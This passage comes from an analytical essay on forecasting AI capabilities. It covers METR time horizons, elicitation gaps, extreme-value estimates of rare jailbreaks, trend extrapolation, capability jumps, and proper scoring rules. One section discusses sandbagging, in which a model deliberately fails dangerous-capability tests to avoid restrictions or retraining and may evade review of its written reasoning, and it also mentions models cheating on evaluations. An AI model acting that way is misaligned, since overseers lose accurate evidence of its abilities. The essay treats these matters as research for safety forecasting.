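METR is least sure about the noise in the task lengths. It estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest listed lengths are therefore probably too high on average, since a task can rank among the longest either because it is long or because its length was overestimated. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to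 zero noise. The corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 was 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes with private tasks only.

METR concludes that reasonable choices generally keep the estimate inside the confidence interval. That is barely true here, because two defensible choices together lower the estimate almost to the interval's lower limit of about 5 hours 18 minutes. The correction is rough, though. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contain, the effect ranged from no change to a 150% longer horizon.

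Correcting other omissions raises the estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included failed human attempts, which raised horizons by 28–47%. If one person finishes a task in six hours and three others give up after ten, six hours probably understates the task's length. METR had left failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. ErnestScribbler also found that ordinary uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by only 14%, whereas a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

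For a forecaster, it helps to express all of this in doublings. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 spans about 3.6 doublings, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.93. Independent errors add by their squares, so another half a doubling for the omitted choices brings the total to

√(0.93² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.06 doublings

The extra spread is small because the original interval is already wide. For an older model whose interval extends a factor of two each way, the same half-doubling would widen the spread by about 40%.

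### The dispute over 80% horizons

A company or an attacker that relies on a model may care more about its 80% horizon than its 50% horizon. The 80% figure is also less certain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outside reanalysis, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long.

The argument depends on the difference between a task of average difficulty and one picked at random. Suppose a model has an 88% chance of completing a one-hour task of average difficulty. Its chance is 99% on the easier half of one-hour tasks and 27% on the harder half. On a random one-hour task, its chance is therefore only 63%, because the hard tasks lower the average much more than the easy ones raise it. The model reaches 80% on random tasks only when they are much shorter. At 50%, the two effects cancel, so the choice of definition makes no difference.

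The reanalysis gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty and less than one minute on random tasks. METR had reported about 15 minutes. The critic interpreted METR's figure as applying to tasks of average difficulty, and so concluded that it greatly overstates how well the model will do on the next task.

People who work with METR replied that METR's method never calculates an average difficulty. It fits a curve to all runs on all tasks, including unusually hard ones, so variation in difficulty already makes the curve shallower and the 80% horizon shorter. The critic then withdrew the claim that METR's figure describes average tasks. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model using the random-task definition and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician's best guess was that the critic's results differed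 because the critic had pooled tasks that people had completed with tasks whose length was only an expert's estimate. When the two are pooled, a bad estimate looks like an unusually hard or easy task. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had human times.

The reply answers most of the case for a tenfold overstatement, but the 80% horizon is still imprecise. For the newest model discussed, METR's figure was 42 minutes and the critic's was about 5, while the statistician's results suggest more than an hour. The critic thinks 80% horizons currently depend mostly on the analyst's prior assumptions. A forecaster who has to use one should probably assume the true value could be several times higher or lower.

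Comparing the benchmark with real work shows a larger gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam projected the benchmark figures from a different capability index rather than measuring them directly. The tasks also differ, since research inside a company is messier and depends more on context. Kwa and colleagues had earlier found a smaller gap of this kind in METR's own code, where outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as its maintainers did. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A time horizon depends on the people and the kind of task used to measure it, and its confidence interval does not cover a change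 in either.

### What better elicitation would add

METR's interval also assumes the agent that METR happened to build, so any elicitation gap lies entirely outside it.

METR tries to keep the gap small. It first runs each new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a scaffold for it (such as Claude Code or Codex), and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the main test and checks whether the model had a large enough budget of tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. METR doesn't say how much these steps raise a typical horizon. The procedure also doesn't include fine-tuning, which anyone with a model's weights can do.

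The most dramatic measured gain is still the one in Barnett and Thiergart's buffer-overflow example, from GPT-4 Turbo's time. Records of how newer agents fail suggest where gains might remain. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and judged that the agent had given up too early in half of them. They found the same problem in about a quarter of GPT-4's failures, where the most common problem was repeating an action that had already failed. A scaffold that prompts the agent to keep going or starts a new attempt might make some of these runs succeed, but the records don't show how many.

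The gain from extra attempts is easier to estimate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 50%, five attempts give 97%. This formula overstates the gain for real tasks. Judging by METR's runs, in which GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon, extra attempts could raise its success rate there from about a half to at most about two-thirds. Extra attempts could help Opus 4.6 more on the longest tasks, where it solved four of 19 reliably but 14 at least some of the time. An attacker who can easily check whether an attempt worked, for instance by seeing whether an exploit opens a connection, could get much closer to 14 successes than to four.

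Weak elicitation mostly leads testers to underestimate a model, because a failure might mean only that they used the wrong prompt or ran out of budget. Testers can also overestimate a model if it cheats on the test or if its developer trained it on the tasks. METR uses automated searches and human reviewers to look for cheating, and adjusts the scores before publication where it finds any. Testers can't make a similar adjustment for prompts that nobody has tried.

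Deliberate underperformance, often called *sandbagging*, would add to the gap. A model that recognised a test of dangerous abilities could fail on purpose, perhaps to avoid restrictions or retraining. Ordinary elicitation might not expose this, because the model could still fail on purpose when given good tools. The errors would also be worst on the tests that matter most for safety. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. However, a model that planned to underperform without writing the plan down could pass a review of its reasoning.

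### Adding a hidden gain to a measured score

Suppose testers measure a 50% horizon of 10 hours, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of one doubling, which is about right for Opus 4.6. If we take the measurement at face value, the true horizon is as likely to be above 10 hours as below. Forty hours is two doublings higher, or two standard deviations, so the chance that the true horizon exceeds 40 hours is 2.3%.

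Now suppose that better elicitation might reveal more. The forecaster gives a 50% chance that the testers already got everything out of the model, a 30% chance that its real horizon is twice as long as the measurement indicates, and a 20% chance that it is four times as long. If the gain is a factor of two, the distribution centres on 20 hours, and 40 hours is only one standard deviation above that. With a gain of four, it centres on 40 hours. The chance of exceeding 40 hours is therefore

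0.5 × 2.3% + 0.3 × 15.9% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 16%

| True 50% horizon | As measured | Allowing for a hidden gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 4 hours | 5 hours |
| Median | 10 hours | 16 hours |
| 90th percentile | 24 hours | 52 hours |
| Chance of more than 40 hours | 2.3% | 16% |
| Chance of more than 80 hours | 0.1% | 4% |

The median rises by about 60%, and the lower end hardly moves. The chance of exceeding 40 hours becomes seven times as large, and the chance of exceeding 80 hours becomes about 29 times as large.

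Multiplying the measured horizon by a typical gain understates the chance of a very long horizon. The average gain in this example is 0.7 of a doubling, a factor of about 1.6. Moving the whole distribution up by that much gives roughly the right median, but only a 10% chance of exceeding 40 hours, compared with 16% when the forecast also includes uncertainty about the size of the gain.

The three probabilities are illustrative, and the result is fairly sensitive to them. Each shift of ten percentage points from "no gain" to "four times" raises the chance of exceeding 40 hours by nearly five points. A forecaster choosing probabilities for a real model would want to know how long the testers worked with it, whether they tried fine-tuning, and how much earlier models improved when retested with better tools.

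Sandbagging needs its own entry, with a low probability and a large gain. If the forecaster moves 5% of the probability from "no gain" to "sixteenfold gain", the median rises only from 16 hours to 17, but the chance of a horizon above 160 hours rises from 0.5% to 3%.

A forecast of METR's next published figure doesn't need this allowance. A forecast of what models can do in messy real work needs both the allowance and a range that extends lower, for the reasons Naam's comparison suggests.

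### The worst of billions of uses

A time horizon describes a model's success rate on typical runs, but for some harms one bad response among billions is enough. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million gets a chatbot to comply with a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, while ten billion uses will contain about a hundred. Testers can't wait for such failures to occur, so they have to extrapolate.

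*Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of river levels, offers a way to do this. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, study a version that Erik Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025. Testers need a score that shows how close each prompt came to causing a failure, even when no failure occurred. They can use *p*, the probability that the model's response would be harmful, and convert it to the scale

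*s* = −ln(−ln *p*)

They rank the prompts and keep the top few, usually ten. If the test had *M* prompts, they estimate that a share *i*/(*M* + 1) of all prompts would score above the *i*-th highest. For many models, the logarithm of this share falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises:

ln(share of prompts scoring above *s*) ≈ *a* × *s* + *b*

The testers fit *a* and *b* to the top scores and extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, where *n* is the expected number of uses. The worst-case forecast is then *s* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.

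Suppose one prompt in a thousand has at least a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful response, and one in ten thousand has at least a 0.1% chance. On the converted scale these are −2.22 and −1.93, so the score rises by 0.29 each time prompts become ten times rarer. If that trend continues for six more tenfold steps, to one prompt in ten billion, the score reaches about −0.21, which corresponds to a 29% chance of a harmful response. That chance would be 11% if the score rose a third more slowly, and 50% if it rose a third faster.

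Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error of such a forecast into several parts. Chance variation in the top scores affects every model's forecast, and with the usual way of assigning shares it makes the forecast slightly too high on average. The true relationship may also be curved, in which case the forecast will be too low if the highest scores rise faster with rarity than a straight line does, and too high if they level off. The most worrying error occurs when deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A random test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. The line is then fitted only to ordinary prompts, and the forecast is too low.

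They designed that experiment so that the forecast would usually fail. They also tried the method on real user prompts that had been marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested, which came from two families and varied about a hundredfold in size. In one example, chosen for its large error, they used 250 prompts to predict the worst of 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. The second set was only about eight times as large as the first, whereas a real deployment might be thousands of times larger than its test.

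The result doesn't show how far off a forecast about weapons advice would be, because an offensive first word is a mild failure, all the prompts came from one collection, and the models were small by current standards. The consistent direction is still a reason to put more probability above the extrapolated line than below it. The choice of score also matters. In another of their experiments, a model leaked a secret password in 388 of 8,064 sampled replies, but 170 of those leaks came only after the first token. A score based only on the start of the reply, as theirs was, would miss them.

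Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures are easier to predict. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the error by a factor of about three. But a model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. When Schwarzer and Niekum left out a safeguard and reused one fixed split of the prompts, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

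The method also assumes that prompts arrive independently, as random draws from a fixed pool. But an attacker who finds the one prompt in ten billion that works can post it online, and by the next day it may be common.

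## Projecting forward with room for sudden jumps

A measured horizon or score describes a model that testers already have. To predict what next year's best model will do, most forecasters draw a line through past results and extend it. The line gives the central estimate. The spread around it has to allow for error in the line's slope, for new models that land above or below the line, and for the chance that progress stops following the trend.

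### From a fitted line to the next model

Time horizons have grown by multiplication, so forecasters plot the logarithm of the horizon against the release date. Steady growth is then a straight line:

*y* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *ε*

Here *y* is the horizon counted in doublings, *t* is the release date, *b* is the number of doublings per month, and *ε* is the amount by which a particular model misses the line. More data gives better estimates of *a* and *b* but doesn't make *ε* smaller, because some models are better than others released in the same month and the test adds noise.

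Suppose *n* past models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of *s*. The uncertainty at a future date is then

for the line: *s* × √(1/*n* + *D*)

for a new model: *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + *D*)

*D* is the squared distance between the future date and the average past release date, divided by the sum of the past release dates' squared distances from that average. It grows as the forecast date moves further ahead. The extra 1 in the second formula accounts for the new model's own scatter.

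The table shows the difference for twelve models released two months apart, with a scatter of 0.6 doublings (a factor of about 1.5).

| Time after the last model | Standard deviation for the line | Standard deviation for a new model | New models inside the line's 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.37 doublings | 0.70 doublings | 50% |
| 12 months | 0.60 doublings | 0.85 doublings | 64% |
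| 24 months | 0.89 doublings | 1.08 doublings | 71% |

Charts of AI progress often show a shaded band around the trend line. If the band shows only uncertainty about the line, a reader who mistakes it for a prediction interval, the range where new models are likely to fall, will be overconfident, especially about the next few months. A forecast may also concern the best of several new models. The best of three models released together will be, on average, about 0.85 standard deviations above a line fitted to typical models, so a forecaster needs to know whether the line was fitted to record-setting models or ordinary releases.

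The slope of the time-horizon trend looked well established. Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240 days. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite and combined the new results with the old ones for early models, the doubling time was 196 days, the same as a fit to the old results alone. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every treatment of the human completion times. The true doubling time could still be different if stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that was untestable.

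Starting from a horizon of one hour, doubling times of 166 to 240 days give a horizon of about 6 to 13 hours after 20 months. This range assumes that the horizon has grown at one steady rate since 2019, but Kwa and colleagues already had evidence against that. OpenAI's o3 lay well above the long-run line (p = 0.006), and a fit to 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days.

### Two trends and the gap between them

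In March 2025 the longest 50% time horizon was about an hour. Take a forecaster who thought at the time that horizons would double either every seven months, as they had since 2019, or every four months, as the latest models suggested. Twenty months later, in November 2026, the horizon would be

2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours, or 2^(20/4) = 32 hours

Averaging the number of doublings under the two trends gives about 15 hours, but a forecast centred there would put much of its probability on a range that is unlikely under either trend. Averaging two experts' quantiles can cause the same problem.

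The alternative is a mixture that puts half of the probability on each trend. The table again uses a scatter of 0.6 doublings. Its middle row shows a single curve with the same overall spread as the mixture.

| Forecast for November 2026 | Less than 5 hours | 12 to 20 hours | More than 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow curve centred on 15 hours | 0.4% | 46% | 1% |
| Wide curve centred on 15 hours | 10% | 24% | 13% |
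| Half on each trend | 9% | 11% | 15% |

The wide curve's tails are about right, so it would do almost as well as the mixture for a safety threshold at 40 hours. For a threshold near 15 hours, the shape in the middle matters more. The mixture has two peaks here because the trends are 2.1 doublings apart, but the peaks would merge if the scatter were more than about 1.1 doublings.

A mixture also makes it easier to update the forecast on new results. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a measured horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or about 2.3 doublings above one hour. The seven-month trend predicted 1.1 doublings by then, and the four-month trend predicted 2.0. Under the assumed scatter, this result was about five times as probable on the faster trend, which would raise that trend's weight from 50% to about 84%. Because the confidence interval on Opus 4.5 is wide, the update should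 be smaller, but still towards the faster trend.

### METR's November 2026 results

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure is close to the 32 hours projected from a four-month doubling time, and about twice the top of the 6-to-13-hour range projected from the long-run slope.

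The comparison is only rough, because the task suites differ. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the new suite contains much longer tasks, and that most of their human completion times are estimates. The horizons from the two suites are also inconsistent. On the old suite, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Nine months of growth at the new rate would have taken that to about 68 hours, well above 27 hours. Measurement error in the 12-hour figure could explain some of the gap.

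Another benchmark shows how far levels can differ when growth rates are similar. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to a separate set of machine-learning tasks and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, with a 95% interval from 3.8 to 5.8. But it gives GPT-5 a horizon of 14.5 hours, more than six times METR's figure, and Opus 4.6 about 38 hours, three times METR's. A forecast of the level on one suite, if checked against another, could be wrong by two doublings even if the trend was exactly right.

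Kwa and colleagues had also projected when models would reach a one-month horizon, defined as 167 working hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval that runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030 in the paper's summary but to mid-2031 in its introduction. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes about 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would get there around September 2027, before the interval begins. Even if the doubling time immediately returned to seven months, they would get there around mid-2028. Growth would have to slow to about one doubling a year for models to arrive as late as the central estimate.

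Kwa and colleagues had warned that their 80% interval covered only noise in the data and some choices of method. It excluded future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks represent real work, which they thought caused most of their uncertainty. They also projected from the 2024–2025 trend alone, which would probably put a one-month horizon in 2027 or even late 2026, but they had little confidence in that trend because it rested on seven models. Readers who quoted only the 80% interval left out this second projection, which now looks closest.

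### Which curve will continue

A forecaster who takes the slope from recent models still has to choose the shape of the curve. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's results for models up to GPT-5.2. A straight line on the logarithmic scale, two curves that bend upwards and one that levels off all fit about equally well, but they give different forecasts.

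| Curve | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic, bending upwards | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law, bending upwards | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
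| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

Judging from these intervals, the chance of a one-month horizon before 2028 is roughly 1% on the straight line, 60% on the quadratic, 45% on the power law, and close to zero on the curve that levels off. An equally weighted mixture of the four gives a chance of a little over a quarter. Equal weights are only a convention, but a forecaster who used the straight line alone would have treated the event as nearly impossible.

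METR prefers an exponential trend, which in the original paper fitted the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did. It rejects a logistic curve, which would eventually level off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and small changes in the data would move the predicted ceiling enormously. Those are good reasons not to publish a ceiling estimated from the data, but weaker reasons to give a slowdown no probability, since a curve that will level off looks exponential until it starts to slow.

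One reason to expect an upward bend is that long projects are easier to divide than short tasks. Cotra points out that people routinely split a year-long project among several colleagues but can rarely split an hour of debugging. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, then agents that can consistently do 80 hours of work might make progress on projects of any size, and the measured horizon would rise sharply. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Automated AI research could also bend the curve upwards. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR attributed most of the recent speed-up in capabilities at Anthropic to AI's contribution to research, and saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

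*METR Time Horizons*, written after METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, predicts that growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027. It calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers could scale this up quickly while it used a small part of their computing budget, but that will be harder once it uses a large part. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, so the slowdown hadn't shown up by then. The mechanism is still plausible and deserves some weight in a forecast for 2027 or 2028.

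The weights should also depend on which ability is being forecast. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. In METR's November tests, according to Faisal, models had to design evaluations that METR could use in its own research. None of the evaluations was good enough, though Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came close. A program can check whether a software exploit works, so a fast trend in coding is decent evidence about hacking, but it is weaker evidence about helping a novice through months of laboratory work.

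### The dispute over emergent abilities

All of these curves are smooth. Researchers have disputed whether abilities can instead appear abruptly since Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* in 2022. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply at about 13 billion parameters. If dangerous abilities behave like this, a trend line fitted to near-zero scores can't predict the jump, and the forecast needs a separate probability that the jump comes next.

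Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric creates most of these jumps. They found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on a large collection of tests appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. Suppose an answer has ten parts and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets full marks with probability *p*^10. As *p* rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the chance of full marks goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%, so gradual improvement looks sudden. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, much of the jump disappeared. They did not claim that real emergence is impossible.

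This suggests forecasting the success rate on each step, which should follow a smoother trend, and then converting it to the outcome of interest. The resulting forecast can be very wide. Suppose an attack needs 20 steps to go right and the forecast for success on each step is 90%, with an 80% prediction interval from 80% to 95%. The chance of completing the attack is then 12%, with an interval from 1% to 36%. Network intrusions often have to succeed at every stage, and in those cases the all-or-nothing metric measures the harm correctly. Victims would face the same jump in completed attacks even if partial-credit scores helped forecasters predict it.

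A third explanation is luck in training. A training run starts from random numbers set by a seed, and changing the seed gives a different model even if everything else stays the same. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many small models on synthetic tasks and found that scores could fall into two groups across seeds, with some runs learning the task well and others hardly learning it. The chance of landing in the successful group rose smoothly with model size, but training only one model at each size could show either steady improvement or a sudden breakthrough. The researchers also found support for this explanation in language models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

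Developers rarely train their largest models more than once, so nobody knows how much the random seed affects them. If it matters, a forecast for the next model should also have two peaks. If a run has a 30% chance of scoring 80% and a 70% chance of scoring 10%, the average is 31%, a score that no run would produce. If four developers each have an independent 30% chance of reaching 80%, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%. Developers who use similar data and methods probably tend to succeed or fail together, which would make that figure lower.

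In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho used published data to test whether scores on particular tasks follow a predictable trend as a model gets better at predicting text. The scores closely followed the expected straight line in only 39% of cases, and small changes to the experimental setup could change the trend completely. They studied scaling within families of models rather than plotting the best models by release date. METR's trend also pools many tasks, which smooths out individual surprises, but forecasts of one narrow ability get no such smoothing. A forecaster with only a few points from a single benchmark should give substantial weight to a different curve, including one that goes down.

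### How often jumps happen

A forecast that includes jumps needs a definition of them. One workable definition is a new record that exceeds the previous one by at least one doubling more than the trend predicted. *WeirdML Time Horizons* has nine steps between record-setting models, from GPT-4 in June 2023 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and only one meets this definition. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, raised the record time horizon from 1.9 hours to 6.2. That is 1.7 doublings in three months, when the trend predicted 0.6.

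The next seven months brought only 0.4 doublings instead of the expected 1.5. By April 2025 the record was back where the trend would have put it without the jump. A jump like this makes progress arrive earlier without permanently raising the curve, so it matters a lot for a forecast six months ahead and less for one several years ahead.

One jump in 32 months is very little evidence about the rate. If jumps arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, and *k* of them occurred in *T* years, a standard estimate of the chance of at least one in the next year is

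1 − (*T* / (*T* + 1))^(*k* + ½)

The added half keeps the estimate above zero when nobody has seen a jump yet. With *k* = 1 and *T* = 2.67, the estimate is 38%. If measurement noise exaggerated the o1-preview result and there was really no jump, the estimate drops to 15%. With two jumps, it would be 55%.

It is often unclear whether a step counts as a jump. On METR's old suite, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was 1.3 doublings in two and a half months. That exceeds a seven-month trend by almost a full doubling but a four-month trend by only 0.7, and the two models' confidence intervals overlap so much that the step could be mostly noise. A forecaster who counts only memorable releases and leaves out quiet periods will also overestimate how often jumps happen. In August 2025, for example, ryan_greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that several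 training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, and far more reinforcement learning, had brought somewhat faster progress that year but no very large jumps.

Jumps are also easy to confuse with a change of slope. Suppose horizons had been doubling every seven months and then grew fourfold in six. If that was a one-off jump and the old slope resumes, horizons will grow about 3.3-fold over the next year. If the doubling time has fallen to three months, they will grow 16-fold. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) describes this problem in the graph of Anthropic's models in METR's assessment. METR had argued that a jump alone could not explain the recent results. dprkay found that a jump at the company's Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, fits quite well. With so few models after the break, the forecast should include both explanations.

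### Adding the jump to the distribution

A simple version of the forecast adds a term to the trend:

*y* at the future date = *y* now + expected growth + scatter + jumps

A trend fitted to past data already includes the average effect of past jumps, so adding a jump term without reducing the steady growth counts those jumps twice. For example, a 30% chance of a jump of 1.5 doublings adds 0.45 doublings on average, so the forecaster should subtract 0.45 doublings from the steady growth.

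The following forecasts start from 27 hours in November 2026 and look one year ahead. The first uses only the 3.6-month doubling, with a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings for scatter and error in the slope. The next adds the jump term just described. Its probability of 30% is a little below the estimate of 38% because the only clear example faded quickly, and its size of 1.5 doublings is somewhat larger than that example because a short record probably doesn't contain the biggest possible jump. The last also gives the doubling time a 50% chance of staying at 3.6 months, a 30% chance of returning to 7, and a 20% chance of falling to 2.4.

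| Forecast for November 2027 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of more than 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend and scatter | 146 hours | 272 hours | 507 hours | 0.4% |
| With a jump term | 119 hours | 254 hours | 704 hours | 4% |
| With a jump term and doubt about the slope | 62 hours | 234 hours | 971 hours | 10% |

The median falls slightly at each step, while the chance of exceeding 1,000 hours, about six months of full-time work, rises 26-fold. Low outcomes also become more likely, mostly because the seven-month trend might return.

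The weights are illustrative, and the starting 27 hours is treated as exact. A forecast of real ability would also need to include the measurement error and the allowance for weak elicitation. These would widen the range in every row, but the trend-only forecast would change most because it has the least spread.

### When no warning sign comes first

Jumps are a particular problem for safety plans that rely on precursor abilities. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes an ability that arrived much sooner than its forecasters expected. They had measured how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning, which matters for safety because developers look for bad intentions in what a model writes. Their median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that this horizon would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Later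 in 2026, they tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and estimated that its horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in their test suite, but even 8 minutes, the bottom of their wider range, would be ahead of the median forecast.

Suppose a developer plans to act when models reach a 50-hour horizon on hacking tasks, because it believes the dangerous level is 200 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the two doublings between those levels give the developer about seven months to prepare, and a test held every six months is certain to occur in that time. But if a single release adds 1.5 doublings just after models pass 50 hours, only half a doubling remains, or less than two months. The chance that a scheduled test occurs in that time drops to about 30%. A jump of two doublings or more could take models past both levels in one release.

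That calculation puts the warning sign and the danger on the same scale. Barnett and Thiergart's objection to relying on precursors, that a breakthrough might skip the expected sequence, goes further, because it means the chosen warning sign might never appear at all. The forecaster can still learn something from not seeing it. Say the dangerous ability had a 10% chance of arriving this year, and that the warning sign would by now have appeared with 70% probability if the ability were on its way and with 10% probability if it were not. If tests find no warning sign, the chance of the ability arriving becomes

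(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 3.6%

The clean test lowers the estimated risk by almost two-thirds. The estimate would fall close to zero only if the developer were almost sure that the warning sign always appears before the dangerous ability, and nobody has a long enough record of past dangerous abilities to support that.

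## Scoring a distribution once the outcome is known

The simplest score for a forecast, the distance between its median and the outcome, ignores the rest of the distribution. Cotra's January 2026 forecast of the longest time horizon at the end of the year had a 20th percentile of 15 hours, a median of 24 and an 80th percentile of 40. Suppose a rival had forecast 12, 24 and 90 hours. If the horizon is 27 hours, both medians are 3 hours off. If it is 100 hours, both are 76 hours off, although the rival gave a 20% chance to a horizon above 90 hours and Cotra gave the same chance to anything above 40.

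Absolute error does encourage forecasters to report their true median. It just can't reward an honest tail, because the tail never enters the calculation.

### Why the rule has to be proper

A *proper scoring rule* grades forecasts so that forecasters get their best average score, as calculated from their own probabilities, by reporting what they actually believe. Many reasonable-looking rules don't have this property.

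Suppose a forecaster thinks a model has a 70% chance of passing a hacking test, and reports a probability *p*. If the penalty is the distance between *p* and the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), the expected penalty is

0.7 × (1 − *p*) + 0.3 × *p* = 0.7 − 0.4*p*

Consider a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.7 probability and reports a probability *p*. Let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the penalty is the distance between *p* and *y*, the expected penalty is smallest at *p* = 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain. The *Brier score*, (*p* − *y*)², fixes this by squaring the distance, which makes the expected penalty smallest when *p* is exactly 0.7.

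Grading intervals by whether they contain the outcome has a similar flaw, since a range from zero to a million hours will always contain it. A proper score for an interval must also penalize width.

### Scores for quantiles and intervals

The *pinball loss* grades a single quantile. If the forecaster gives the value *q* for the quantile with probability *τ*, and the outcome is *y*, the loss is

*τ* × (*y* − *q*) if *y* is at or above *q*

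(1 − *τ*) × (*q* − *y*) if *y* is below *q*

The loss for an 80th percentile forecast is 0.8 for each hour the outcome is above it and 0.2 for each hour the outcome is below it. Raising the forecast therefore reduces the expected loss as long as the chance of a higher outcome is more than 20%, so the forecaster does best by reporting the true 80th percentile. If the outcome is 27 hours, the loss is 2.6 for Cotra's 80th percentile and 12.6 for the rival's. If the outcome is 100 hours, the losses are 48 and 8.

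The *interval score* grades a range from *l* to *u*. With *α* as the probability left outside the range, it is

(*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × (distance by which *y* falls outside the range)

The score is the width of the range plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, and lower is better. The penalty is 2/*α* times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the range. For a 60% interval, *α* is 0.4, so each hour outside the range adds 5 to the score.

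| Outcome | January forecast (15 to 40 hours) | Rival (12 to 90 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 25 + 0 = 25 | 78 + 0 = 78 |
| 100 hours | 25 + 300 = 325 | 78 + 50 = 128 |

The rival's wider range makes its score 53 points worse if the outcome is 27 hours and 197 points better if it is 100. If these were the only possible outcomes, the wider forecast would do better on average only if the 100-hour outcome had more than a 53/250 chance, or about 21%. Someone who thought that chance was 10% should prefer the narrower range. Over all possible outcomes, the rival scores better only when the horizon exceeds about 51 hours.

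Forecasters who give a median and several intervals can receive a *weighted interval score*:

WIS = (½ × |*y* − *m*| + sum of (*α*/2) × interval score) / (*K* + ½)

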